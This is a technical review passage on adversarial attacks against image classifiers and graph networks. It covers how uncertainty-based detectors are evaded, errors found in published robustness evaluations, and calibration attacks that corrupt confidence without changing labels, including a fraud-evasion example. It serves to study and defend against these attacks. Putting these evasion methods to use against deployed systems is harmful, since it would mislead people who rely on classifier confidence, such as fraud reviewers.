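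Rescaling the logits also can't repair a gradient that fails elsewhere in the system. Some defences compress an image before classifying it, and the compression step can make the gradient useless. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of one such defence with random noise and found that the attack performed about as well, so the real gradient had been giving it little help. Coding errors can also hide the gradient, as they did in some evaluations of Bayesian networks. Increasing the perturbation budget is a useful check for all these faults. If accuracy doesn't fall to zero once the attacker can change the image completely, the attack is broken.

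Some defences still rely on changing the scale of the logits. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying them by a new random number for every query, to mislead attackers who can see only the output probabilities. This doesn't remove the adversarial examples, and an attacker who has the weights can skip the multiplication. An attacker without the weights who sees precise probabilities for at least three classes can cancel the random number by taking the differences between the logarithms of the probabilities and dividing one difference by another.

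## Can model uncertainty reveal adversarial examples?

Misclassifying an altered image does less harm if the system flags the image as suspicious and withholds its prediction. Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble, or between networks sampled from a Bayesian neural network, could provide a warning signal. Training determines a network's behaviour only on inputs like the training data. If an attack changes an image in a direction in which the training images never vary, networks that agree on ordinary images may therefore disagree on the altered one.

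Suppose each input has two features, and the second is zero throughout the training data. A network computes the margin $3x_1 + w x_2$ in favour of the correct class, and the data do not constrain $w$. The clean input (1, 0) has a margin of 3 and a confidence of 0.953 whatever $w$ is. An attacker who has studied a network with $w = 5$ lowers the second feature by 1, so that network's margin drops to −2. The table shows what happens if the system averages over several plausible networks. Mutual information, from the entropy decomposition, measures their disagreement.

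| Values of $w$ in the average | Probability of the correct class after the attack | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| −5 and 5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Averaging over −5 and 5 keeps the label correct and produces strong disagreement, whereas averaging over 4 and 6 produces little disagreement and a prediction almost as wrong as the single network's. Uncertainty can therefore reveal this attack only if the averaged networks cover the range of behaviour consistent with the data.

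### A proof for idealised models

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves that a Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. Its definition of adversarial examples covers both small changes to an input that move the network from one confident label to another and meaningless images far from the data that get a confident label.

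Their first condition is that the network has all the invariances of the data. If shifting a digit by two pixels never changes which digit it is, the shift mustn't change the network's answer either. The other condition is that the network recognises inputs far from everything it has seen, through high mutual information. With two classes, and "confident" meaning a probability above 0.9, the proof goes like this:

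1. The network assigns probability 1 to the correct class for every training input. By the first condition, it does the same for every variant of a training input that has the same label.
2. The output changes continuously with the input, so each of these points has a ball around it, perhaps a tiny one, in which the probability stays above 0.9.
3. Outside all the balls, the second condition requires a mutual information above 0.325 nats, which is the entropy of a 0.9 prediction.
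4. The entropy of the averaged prediction is never smaller than the mutual information, so outside the balls the confidence must be below 0.9.

Every input therefore gets either a confident label that is right or a prediction without confidence.

Without the invariances, the result would be trivial. A model that answered only on near-copies of its training images would be safe but useless. Gal and Smith give the example of two concentric spheres, each a separate class. A network that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both.

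Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove that such a network exists. The second condition also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires disagreement to be high wherever a confident answer would be unjustified. A refusal counts as a success under the theorem, so an attacker could still make the system refuse to classify a clear photograph of a cat.

### Which condition do real networks fail?

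Gal and Smith used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to approximate an ideal Bayesian network. They trained a generator on handwritten digits, then used it to produce images of only 0, 1 and 4 from a distribution they had specified, so that they could calculate how probable each image was. As an attack altered images to fool an ordinary network, the images became less probable. The Bayesian network's mutual information was higher for less probable images, as the theory requires.

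They then ran an iterative attack that had won a 2017 competition. When allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.2, it changed the label on 97% of images for the ordinary network and 32% for the Bayesian one. Random noise of the same size changed the label on 3% and 23%, respectively, so the attack did only a little better than noise against the Bayesian network. But the attack drew new weights for each gradient, so no single step targeted the averaged prediction, and it did not optimize for low uncertainty.

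Monte Carlo dropout did worse. On the ordinary digit dataset, its uncertainty had "holes", regions far from the training data where the mutual information was near zero although Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a higher value. Gal and Smith used these holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. They laid a grid over a two-dimensional map of images, measured the network's uncertainty at each grid point, and picked the points furthest from the training data where uncertainty was still low. The resulting images were garbage that the network labeled with high confidence. An ensemble of separately trained dropout networks covered some of the holes.

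So dropout fails the second condition. Ordinary ReLU networks also fail it, by the theorem about inputs far from the training data. The members of Young's ensembles agreed on inputs where they should have disagreed, so averaging several networks does not guarantee that the condition is met.

The first condition is harder to assess. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that checking it would mean testing the network against every symmetry of the data. It is also unclear which condition applies to small alterations. A change of 8/255 per colour value doesn't alter what a photograph shows, so one could call the altered photograph a variant with the same label. A confident mistake on it would then violate the first condition. If the altered photograph instead counts as lying outside the data, the same mistake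 violates the second. Either way, the practical question for a detector is whether disagreement rises on attacked images.

### Detectors based on dropout

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, review earlier attempts to detect adversarial examples using model uncertainty. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed using the uncertainty of a dropout network, reasoning that adversarial inputs lie outside the region of real images. Carlini and Wagner broke this detector the same year, along with most others of the time. Rawat and colleagues also reported good detection in 2017 with four Bayesian methods, but they tested only the one-step FGSM attack on handwritten digits. Even Bortolussi and colleagues, who argue that Bayesian networks are robust, accept that suitable attacks easily fool such detectors.

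A year later, Smith and Gal used a 50-layer ResNet with dropout on photographs of cats and dogs, and reported that epistemic uncertainty in particular might help to detect PGD attacks. Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three errors:

- The code left batch normalisation in training mode. In that mode, the network rescales its internal values using the other images in the batch. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so the detector could have told the groups apart by their batch averages.
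- The experiment included noisy images as a control. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which destroyed most of the content. The noisy images all came out looking much alike, and the network was very certain about them.
- The network already output probabilities, and the attack software applied the softmax to them again. This turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27. With ten classes, even complete certainty comes out as 0.23. The attack then follows a distorted loss.

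The first two errors made the detector look better than it was, and the third weakened the attack. After Feng and colleagues corrected them, the detector did no better than random rejection, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. They also built a stronger attack, which first caused the network to misclassify inputs with dropout switched off and then lowered the uncertainty over 40 steps. This attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

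### When the average gradient vanishes

In 2020, Carbone and colleagues argued that Bayesian averaging protects the label itself, because the gradients of the individual networks cancel. In the example with $w = -5$ and $w = 5$, an attacker would raise the second feature to fool the first network and lower it to fool the second network. The two gradients are equal and opposite at the clean input, so their average gives an attacker no direction in which to change that feature.

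Carbone and colleagues proved that, for an infinitely wide network with zero loss, another set of weights always exists that fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient in directions leading away from the data. They conjectured that the average would vanish. Two years later, Bortolussi and colleagues proved the conjecture under stated assumptions. With independent Gaussian priors on the weights, an infinitely wide Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its average output at $x$ has the form

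$$\sum_i c_i\, K(x, x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs, the $c_i$ are fixed numbers and $K$ measures similarity. For fully connected networks, $K$ depends only on the dot products $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot x_i$ and $x_i \cdot x_i$. Now suppose all the data lie on a flat subspace, such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space, and move $x$ slightly off it in a perpendicular direction $v$. To first order, $x \cdot x_i$ changes in proportion to $v \cdot x_i$ and $x \cdot x$ in proportion to $v \cdot x$. Both are zero, so the average output has no slope in that direction.

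The cancellation requires infinite width, the exact posterior and data on a flat subspace. It holds for any number of training examples, although Feng and colleagues describe it as a result about infinite data. Unlimited data matter for the directions along the subspace, where an attacker cannot increase the loss of a network that is right everywhere.

It is unclear how much this would protect a real network. Images probably don't lie on a flat subspace, since the average of two photographs is usually not a plausible photograph. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because distant training points have little influence for many choices of $K$. They also concede that the theorem covers only gradient-based attacks, and that FGSM could still succeed with a tiny gradient if its signs were informative. A zero gradient at one point also doesn't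 rule out harmful changes a short distance away. In the two-feature example, the gradient along the second feature is exactly zero at the clean input, but lowering that feature by 1 still cuts the probability of the correct class from 0.953 to 0.56.

The paper's experiments partly support the theory. On a toy regression problem with data along a line, the average slope away from the line fell from 0.056 to 0.013 as a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network grew from 16 to 512 hidden units. With ordinary training, it fell from 0.434 to 0.123. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 86% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 51% with variational inference and 33% with ordinary training. These accuracies depend on the strength of the attack, which averaged the gradients of the separate networks.

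### Errors in the attacks

To attack a system that averages its networks' predictions, an attacker should compute the loss of the averaged prediction and follow its gradient. Averaging the networks' gradients is the more natural way to turn the theorem into an attack, but it targets the average loss instead, and the results can be very different. For example, with ten networks and two classes, one alteration might make a single network assign the correct class a probability of one in a billion and leave the other nine at 0.9. The average loss is then 2.17, but the averaged probability is still 0.81, so the system chooses the correct label. Another alteration might lower all ten networks to 0.3. The average loss is then only 1.20, but the system chooses the wrong label. An attacker maximizing the average loss would choose the first alteration, which fails.

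Feng and colleagues found this mistake in the code behind the papers by Carbone and Bortolussi and their colleagues, together with the double softmax. The networks also had very large logits, which caused accidental gradient masking. Feng and colleagues corrected the loss, divided the logits by 100 while searching for adversarial examples, and then tested the examples on the original, unscaled network. These are the accuracies on handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3:

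| Inference method | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Almost all of the apparent robustness to PGD was an artefact. Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that these experiments show the theorem's effect in finite networks, but not the theorem itself.

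Bortolussi and colleagues also used an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and Bayesian networks again resisted it better than ordinary ones. This is weaker support than it looks, because if the output probabilities have rounded to exactly 0 or 1, a tiny change to a pixel doesn't change them, and the estimated gradient may be zero for the same reason as the exact one.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a third defence in 2021, which added a penalty during training. Their test code computed each gradient from one randomly chosen network and set the PGD step size to at least 10,000, even though pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Correcting these faults lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.16.

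All of these papers made the double-softmax mistake. It is easy to make because standard attack software is designed for logits, while a Bayesian network usually returns averaged probabilities. Feng and colleagues recommend watching the gradients during an attack, and keeping dropout on while holding the normalisation layers fixed.

### Four inference methods and three tasks

Faulty tests don't prove that Bayesian networks are vulnerable, so Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. They compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference, a newer method that works with the distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. They used MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing images and CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. Their white-box attacks used ten sampled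 networks at each step.

The first task was plain classification. Under PGD, all four Bayesian methods had accuracy below 1% on digits with a small convolutional network, compared with 1.1% for the ordinary version of that network. On CIFAR-10, the three methods tested had accuracy between 4.2% and 5.3%, and an ordinary ResNet had 4.7%. Under FGSM, however, function-space inference kept 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary network kept 24%, so testing with FGSM alone would have suggested a substantial Bayesian advantage.

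The second task was to detect attacked images. The test set was half clean and half attacked, and the system rejected the most uncertain images first. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy on the remaining images and averaged it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Suppose the network is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100% once half the images are rejected. The worst possible detector rejects all the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero. Random rejection keeps it at 50%. If the rise and fall are treated as straight lines, the average accuracies are 87.5% for the perfect detector and 12.5% for the worst, which are the limits Feng and colleagues quote.

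The true limits are slightly narrower because the lines are actually curves. When a perfect detector has rejected 25 of 100 images, 50 of the remaining 75 are right, which is 67% rather than the 75% a straight line would give. Averaging along the curves gives limits of about 84.7% and 15.3%, so a score near 15% is already as bad as possible.

The plain PGD attack perturbed the image only to change the predicted label. A two-stage version, PGD+, used 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the total uncertainty, while keeping the image within the perturbation budget around the original.

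In the third task, half the images came from an unfamiliar collection, such as images of clothing for a network trained on digits. The attacker altered only the unfamiliar images to make the network certain about them. The score works the same way, because every label the network gives an unfamiliar image is wrong.

| Data | Inference method | Attacked images, PGD | Attacked images, PGD+ | Unfamiliar images, no attack | Unfamiliar images, PGD |
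|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Digits | Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Digits | Variational | 35.3% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Digits | Function-space | 38.8% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| Clothing | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 47.7% | 41.3% | 77.6% | 45.1% |
| Clothing | Dropout | 31.9% | 28.9% | 77.1% | 21.4% |
| Clothing | Variational | 30.7% | 24.9% | 75.3% | 16.8% |
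| Clothing | Function-space | 30.9% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 22.9% | 19.7% | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational | 19.8% | 19.9% | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 20.8% | 20.1% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

In most rows, the networks were *more* certain about attacked images than about clean ones, so a system that rejected uncertain inputs would have discarded the clean images and kept the attacked ones. On unfamiliar images, function-space inference had the best scores on digits and CIFAR-10 without an attack, but dropped to the lowest possible scores under attack.

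Plain PGD achieved most of this in the second task without targeting uncertainty, probably because the attack doesn't stop when the label changes. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the probability of the correct class falls towards zero, so PGD continues until the averaged prediction puts nearly all its probability on a wrong class. This can only happen if the networks in the average agree. With two classes and 0.99 on the wrong one, the mutual information can't exceed 0.056 nats. FGSM takes a single step and often stops short of this point, which would explain why early tests with FGSM were so encouraging.

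Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a partial exception. Feng and colleagues write that all the methods came close to the minimum, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's 60% on digits was better than random rejection. On clothing it did worse than random. Its lead over the other methods fits Gal and Smith's view that better inference gives better uncertainty estimates, though it did not improve robust accuracy.

This network may still have fallen short of the idealised one in the theorems. It had about 100,000 weights, and the sampler discarded 100 samples and kept the next 100, taking only 20 small steps for each. A run that short may have explored only a small part of the posterior. Feng and colleagues leave open what would happen with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on larger networks. But nobody can currently deploy such a network, and two other results make it less likely that a closer approximation to the ideal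 would resist attack. In 2021, Blaas found no difference in robustness between Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and ordinary training. In 2018, Grosse and colleagues successfully attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of Gaussian process classifiers, and Bayesian neural networks become Gaussian processes when they are infinitely wide.

The budgets were also large. With smaller ones, robust accuracy varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, but Feng and colleagues still saw no clear advantage for Bayesian networks.

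### A reliable detector would also be a robust classifier

Tramèr proved in 2022 that a robust detector of adversarial examples can be converted into a robust classifier. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag an adversarial input and doesn't have to label it correctly.

Suppose a classifier and detector together accept every clean image, and never accept a wrongly labelled image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a clean one. Someone then alters a clean image by at most $\varepsilon/2$. We can classify the altered image by searching all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and returning the classifier's label for that image. The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2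 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, so its label must be right.

The new classifier always gives an answer and withstands attacks of half the size, but it is too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 image and a distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take nine levels, so there are $9^{3072}$ candidate images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the accepted image.

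Because this takes so much computation, the proof doesn't rule out a fast, reliable detector. But nearly perfect detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would mean that a nearly perfectly robust classifier exists at 4/255, even if running it took an impractical amount of computation. Feng and colleagues note that, among defences tested at standard perturbation budgets, only results from adversarial training have held up over the years. Those classifiers are far from perfect, so a claim of near-perfect detection deserves as much suspicion as a claim of near-perfect robustness.

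### Detectors from 2026

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids Tramèr's argument by testing a whole batch of incoming images against a reference set of clean ones, rather than judging each image individually. It measures uncertainty with two statistics instead of disagreement between models. One compares how widely the two sets spread out in the classifier's last hidden layer. The other compares how the features vary when random noise is added to each image.

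To set the alarm threshold, the method repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and recomputes the combined statistic. It raises an alarm at the 5% level if the statistic for the real split is more extreme than for about 95% of the random ones. This limits false alarms on clean data to 5% of batches, whatever the attack, provided the reference set represents the incoming images.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which raised the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's own statistic. The table gives the share of fully attacked batches that each test caught, for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255:

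| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread only | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Feature spread only | Adaptive | 18.6% | 32.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise only | PGD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| Response to noise only | Adaptive | 38.8% | 71.4% | 91.4% |
| Combined | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Combined | Adaptive | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

Feature spread alone looked flawless until the adaptive test cut its detection rate on small batches to less than a fifth. The combined test performed much better, apparently because it was hard for the attack to make the features stable under noise while still fooling the classifier. This is evidence of robustness, but it comes from a single adaptive attack designed by the detector's inventors.

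An attacker can also avoid detection if their images are mixed with clean ones from other users. When 80% of a batch of 50 images was clean, the combined test caught only 35% of batches, even under ordinary PGD. Larger batches help, but this kind of test is unlikely to stop an attacker who needs just one altered image to get through. A harmless change in the incoming images can also cause a false alarm.

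*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) judges single images. It makes ten slightly altered copies of each image, by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and measures how much the classifier's labels and features change. An evidential model then uses these measurements to produce a prediction and an uncertainty score. The system also includes a separate network trained to recognise five kinds of attack. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the AUROC was 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD and 88 to 91% for patches and other visible changes. It was 86.5% for a combination of PGD and rotation or scaling that was not used in training.

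None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. The obvious next step for an attacker would be to look for a wrong label that survives flipping and blurring, which would lower the scores the system relies on. Boughdiri and colleagues describe their attacker as having full access to the classifier, but they report no attack optimised against these scores, and they list adaptive attacks as a remaining risk. Their account of the training also raises doubts, because the evidential model sorts images into one clean and five attacked classes but supposedly learned from clean images alone. The dropout detectors of 2017 and 2018 had similarly good results against attacks that were not designed to evade them, so the AUROC figures are little evidence of how well the system would detect attacks that were.

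## Can an attacker corrupt the confidence and leave the label alone?

Feng and colleagues' PGD+ attack changed an image's predicted label and then hid the mistake by lowering the uncertainty. An attacker can also leave every label unchanged and alter only the confidence, lowering it where the classifier is right and raising it where it is wrong. Accuracy then stays the same, but anyone who uses the confidence to decide which answers to trust will trust the wrong ones.

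Here are four predictions from a two-class classifier, before and after such an attack:

| Prediction | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Right | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Wrong | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The accuracy is 75% in both columns, and the average confidence is also the same because both contain the same four numbers. A system that answers only when the confidence is at least 0.7 would answer three of the four inputs either way. Before the attack, all three answers are right, but afterwards the most confident one is wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve rises from 0.06 to 0.52. Temperature scaling can't restore the original order.

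Reordering predictions by confidence takes much smaller changes than reversing a label. In the earlier linear model with 3,072 pixel values, shifting every pixel by 1/255 moves the margin by about 0.6. If a correct prediction has a margin of 3, reversing its label takes a shift of about 5/255. If a wrong prediction has a margin of 2, the attacker can rank it above the correct one by raising its margin and lowering the other's by just over 0.5 each, which takes a shift of less than 1/255 per image.

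### Ranking mistakes above correct answers

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that corrupts the confidence without changing the label, and tests it mainly on ImageNet. The attack takes one gradient step to lower the confidence if the prediction is right, or raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the label changes, it retries with a smaller step. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve when the attacker has the network's weights. The budgets limit the change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

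| Uncertainty score | Network | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| Softmax | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.553 |
| Softmax | MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.377 | 0.625 |
| Ensemble of ten | ResNet-50 | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |
| Dropout, entropy | MobileNetV2 | 0.095 | 0.343 | 0.623 |
| Dropout, variance | MobileNetV2 | 0.120 | 0.371 | 0.624 |

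These areas are close to the worst possible. If a network has an error rate of $e$ and assigns higher confidence to every mistake than to any correct answer, the area is $e(1 + \ln(1/e))$. EfficientNet-B0 is wrong on 22.3% of the images, so its largest possible area is 0.558, and the attack reached 0.553. Ranking the predictions at random would give 0.223. A user who kept only the 20% of predictions with the highest confidence after the attack would get almost all mistakes, though the network's overall accuracy was still 77.7%.

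A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3/255, far below the usual 8/255. The smaller budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step on the 255-step scale, so rounding the colour values to whole numbers when saving the image would erase most of the change. The results in that column therefore apply to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network, not to one who uploads an ordinary image file.

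The attack also worked without access to the target's weights. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the changes on ten other ResNet-50s and queried the target only for its labels. With a budget of 0.005, the area rose to 0.437 for a ResNet-50 and 0.185 for EfficientNet-B0. The attack did the most damage when the target had the same architecture as the models used to compute the changes, but it nearly tripled the area even when the architectures differed.

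Averaging several networks gave some protection against the smaller budget of 0.0005, where the area was 0.269 for a single network, 0.177 for an ensemble of three, 0.155 for five and 0.134 for ten. At 0.005, the ensembles lost most of this advantage. Dropout gave little protection, even when the score was the variance between passes, which is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. With the larger budget, attacking the softmax confidence damaged the variance score more than attacking the variance directly.

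Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide whether to answer. On CIFAR-10, one version answered 77.8% of the images with an error rate of 0.67%. Under attack, with coverage held at the same level, the error rate rose to 8.29%. The network misclassified 6.46% of all the images, so its error rate would have been 8.30% if it had answered every image it got wrong. It was therefore answering virtually all of them. Answering every image in the dataset would have given a lower error rate, 6.46%.

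One of the EfficientNets was trained with a form of adversarial training designed to improve ordinary accuracy. Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that this gave no significant protection. That is true at 0.005, where the area was 0.570, but at 0.0005 the area was 0.145, half that of the ordinary network. They suggest that adversarial training concentrates on changes large enough to cause mistakes, and that training on smaller changes might help more.

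The attacker has to know the true labels, because the direction of each step depends on whether the prediction is right. These labels may be hard to get for a large collection of other people's photographs. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest substituting the labels of another accurate model, or ignoring the true labels and raising the confidence of one kind of answer while lowering that of another. The problem matters less to someone who alters only their own inputs, since a fraudster, for example, knows which of their transactions are fraudulent.

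### How far can an attack move the calibration error?

Emde and colleagues measured how similar attacks affect ECE in the ordinary and adversarially trained networks described earlier. Each attack raises or lowers the probability of either the true label or the predicted one, without changing the prediction. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarial |
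|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06% | 20.69% | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lower the true label | 18.79% | 23.51% | 47.23% | 11.62% |
| Raise the true label | 2.49% | 21.84% | 1.06% | 7.36% |
| Lower the predicted label | 11.87% | 25.59% | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Raise the predicted label | 5.19% | 11.92% | 23.72% | 0.91% |

Lowering the true label's probability makes right predictions less confident and tends to make wrong ones more confident. This attack raised the standard ImageNet network's calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%. It does more harm than moving every confidence in the same direction because it puts right and wrong predictions into different confidence bins, where their errors can't cancel. An attacker without the true labels can only target the predicted label, but doing so still raised the calibration error to about 24 or 25%.

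The attacks had much less effect on the adversarially trained ImageNet network, whose highest calibration error at this budget was 13.54%. Raising its confidence reduced the error to 0.91%, because the network was initially underconfident. Suppose a network is 60% accurate with an average confidence of 0.51. Raising every confidence by 0.09 closes the gap, but raising it by 0.12 makes the network overconfident by 0.03. The error rose in a similar way when Emde and colleagues increased the budget to 3/255, reaching 3.42% after the same attack. To harm calibration, an attacker would lower this network's confidence instead.

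On CIFAR-10, adversarial training again limited the attacker's influence. The worst attack raised the ordinary network's calibration error by about 16 percentage points and the robust network's by 5. But the robust network was so underconfident that its calibration error without an attack, 20.69%, was higher than the ordinary network's under the worst attack.

### Lowering confidence is easier than raising it

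Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four attacks on a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT). One lowers every confidence and another raises every confidence. "Maximum miscalibration" lowers the confidence of right predictions and raises that of wrong ones, and the last attack moves each confidence towards a random target. These are the ECE figures when the attacker could only query the network:

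| Attack | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| Lower | 0.540 | 0.572 | 0.396 |
| Raise | 0.124 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.616 | 0.419 |
| Random | 0.558 | 0.549 | 0.399 |

Raising the confidence of an accurate network adds little to its ECE because its confidence can't exceed its accuracy by much. The traffic-sign network was 97.2% accurate, so full confidence in every answer would give an ECE of only 0.028. The ViT was underconfident, so the same attack improved its calibration, as it did for Emde and colleagues' robust network. The attack can still do harm when the ECE is low. If the network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, raising its confidence in that one answer could matter a great deal.

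In theory, an attack could raise ECE to at most $1 - q/K$, where $q$ is the accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. ECE reaches this limit when every wrong prediction has a confidence of 1 and every right one has $1/K$. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the limit is 0.99, well above the measured 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. Their objective may also contribute, since it only narrows the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes. If those two share nearly all the probability, the attack can't improve the objective once each has about half.

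Lowering confidence also took fewer queries. For CIFAR-100 images on which the ResNet-50 was about 90% confident, the median attack needed about 6 queries to lower the confidence by ten points and 31 to raise it by about as much. Much of the difference comes from the softmax. With two classes, raising the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 requires increasing the logit margin by 2.4, while a decrease of 0.8 is enough to lower it to 0.80.

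Detectors built for ordinary attacks did worse against these. On CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense had an AUROC of 100% on images from the ordinary query-based attack, but only 52% on images from the version that raised confidence. When the attacker used the traffic-sign network's weights, however, all three detectors in the study had an AUROC of at least 87%.

Most defences also failed. After temperature scaling, the ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.034 on clean CIFAR-100 images and 0.643 under the maximum miscalibration attack, slightly worse than the uncorrected network. PGD-based adversarial training reduced the ECE under attack to 0.431 but lowered accuracy by nine points. Two networks from the RobustBench leaderboard did better, with the attack raising their ECE from 0.137 to 0.248 and from 0.190 to 0.209. However, they were only 69% and 62% accurate, and like the robust networks in Ledda et al.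 and Emde et al., they were poorly calibrated before the attack.

Obadinma and colleagues' own correction, compression scaling, did best overall. It squeezes confidences into a narrower range by mapping low ones to higher ones, on the assumption that an accurate network's low confidences probably come from an attack. On CIFAR-100, it held the ResNet-50's ECE under attack to 0.218. The mapping reduces the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but it appears to keep confidences in the same order, so it can't move a confident mistake back below the correct answers, as selective prediction requires.

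### Attacks through a network of connections

A graph neural network classifies items partly by the other items they connect to. A bank might use one to judge accounts by their transactions. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended calibration attacks to such networks. In its example, a fraudster transacts with trusted accounts so that the system becomes more confident that the fraudster's own account is legitimate. A fraudster already labelled as fraudulent could instead mix in honest connections, so that the fraud score falls from 99% to 60% and the case goes to a slow manual review.

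The attacker in this study could only add or remove connections to the target node. A connection can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel's colour can, so a single edit may change the label by accident. When Dang and colleagues adapted the image attack directly, it succeeded in 76 of 100 attempts. Their improved version, which searches several sets of edits at once and avoids edits likely to change the label, succeeded in all 100. Random edits also succeeded every time and achieved about two-thirds of the improved attack's reduction in confidence, so even an unsophisticated attack can lower these networks' confidence.

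The effect on ECE was smaller than for images. For a network with temperature scaling, the improved attack raised ECE from about 0.045 to 0.089 on Cora and from about 0.055 to 0.135 on PubMed, both collections of linked scientific papers. With DCGC, a correction that also adjusts the weights of the connections, ECE under attack was much lower, at 0.028 on Cora and 0.065 on PubMed. Across eight collections and nine corrections, the improved attack never raised ECE above 0.17.

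Dang and colleagues also present a theorem that networks are more vulnerable to these attacks when they are more accurate or have more classes. For an ideal attack that lowers confidence, the ECE is the accuracy minus $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. A network with 90% accuracy could therefore reach an ECE of 0.4 with two classes and 0.8 with ten. This part makes sense, because an accurate network's confidence can drop further.

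Their formula for attacks that raise confidence is

$$\frac{(K-2)\,\mathrm{acc} + 1}{K},$$

which can't be right for ordinary ECE. A network that is always right and always fully confident is perfectly calibrated, but the formula gives it an error of $(K-1)/K$. The ECE at full confidence is one minus the accuracy, so accurate networks are *less* exposed to this attack, which agrees with the results for images. In Dang and colleagues' own experiments, raising confidence never produced an ECE above 0.09.

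### Stated confidence in language models

When a language model writes its confidence as a number, it can give the same answer with "60%" instead of "90%", or a different answer with the same number. Softmax confidence is more constrained, because lowering it far enough changes the label.

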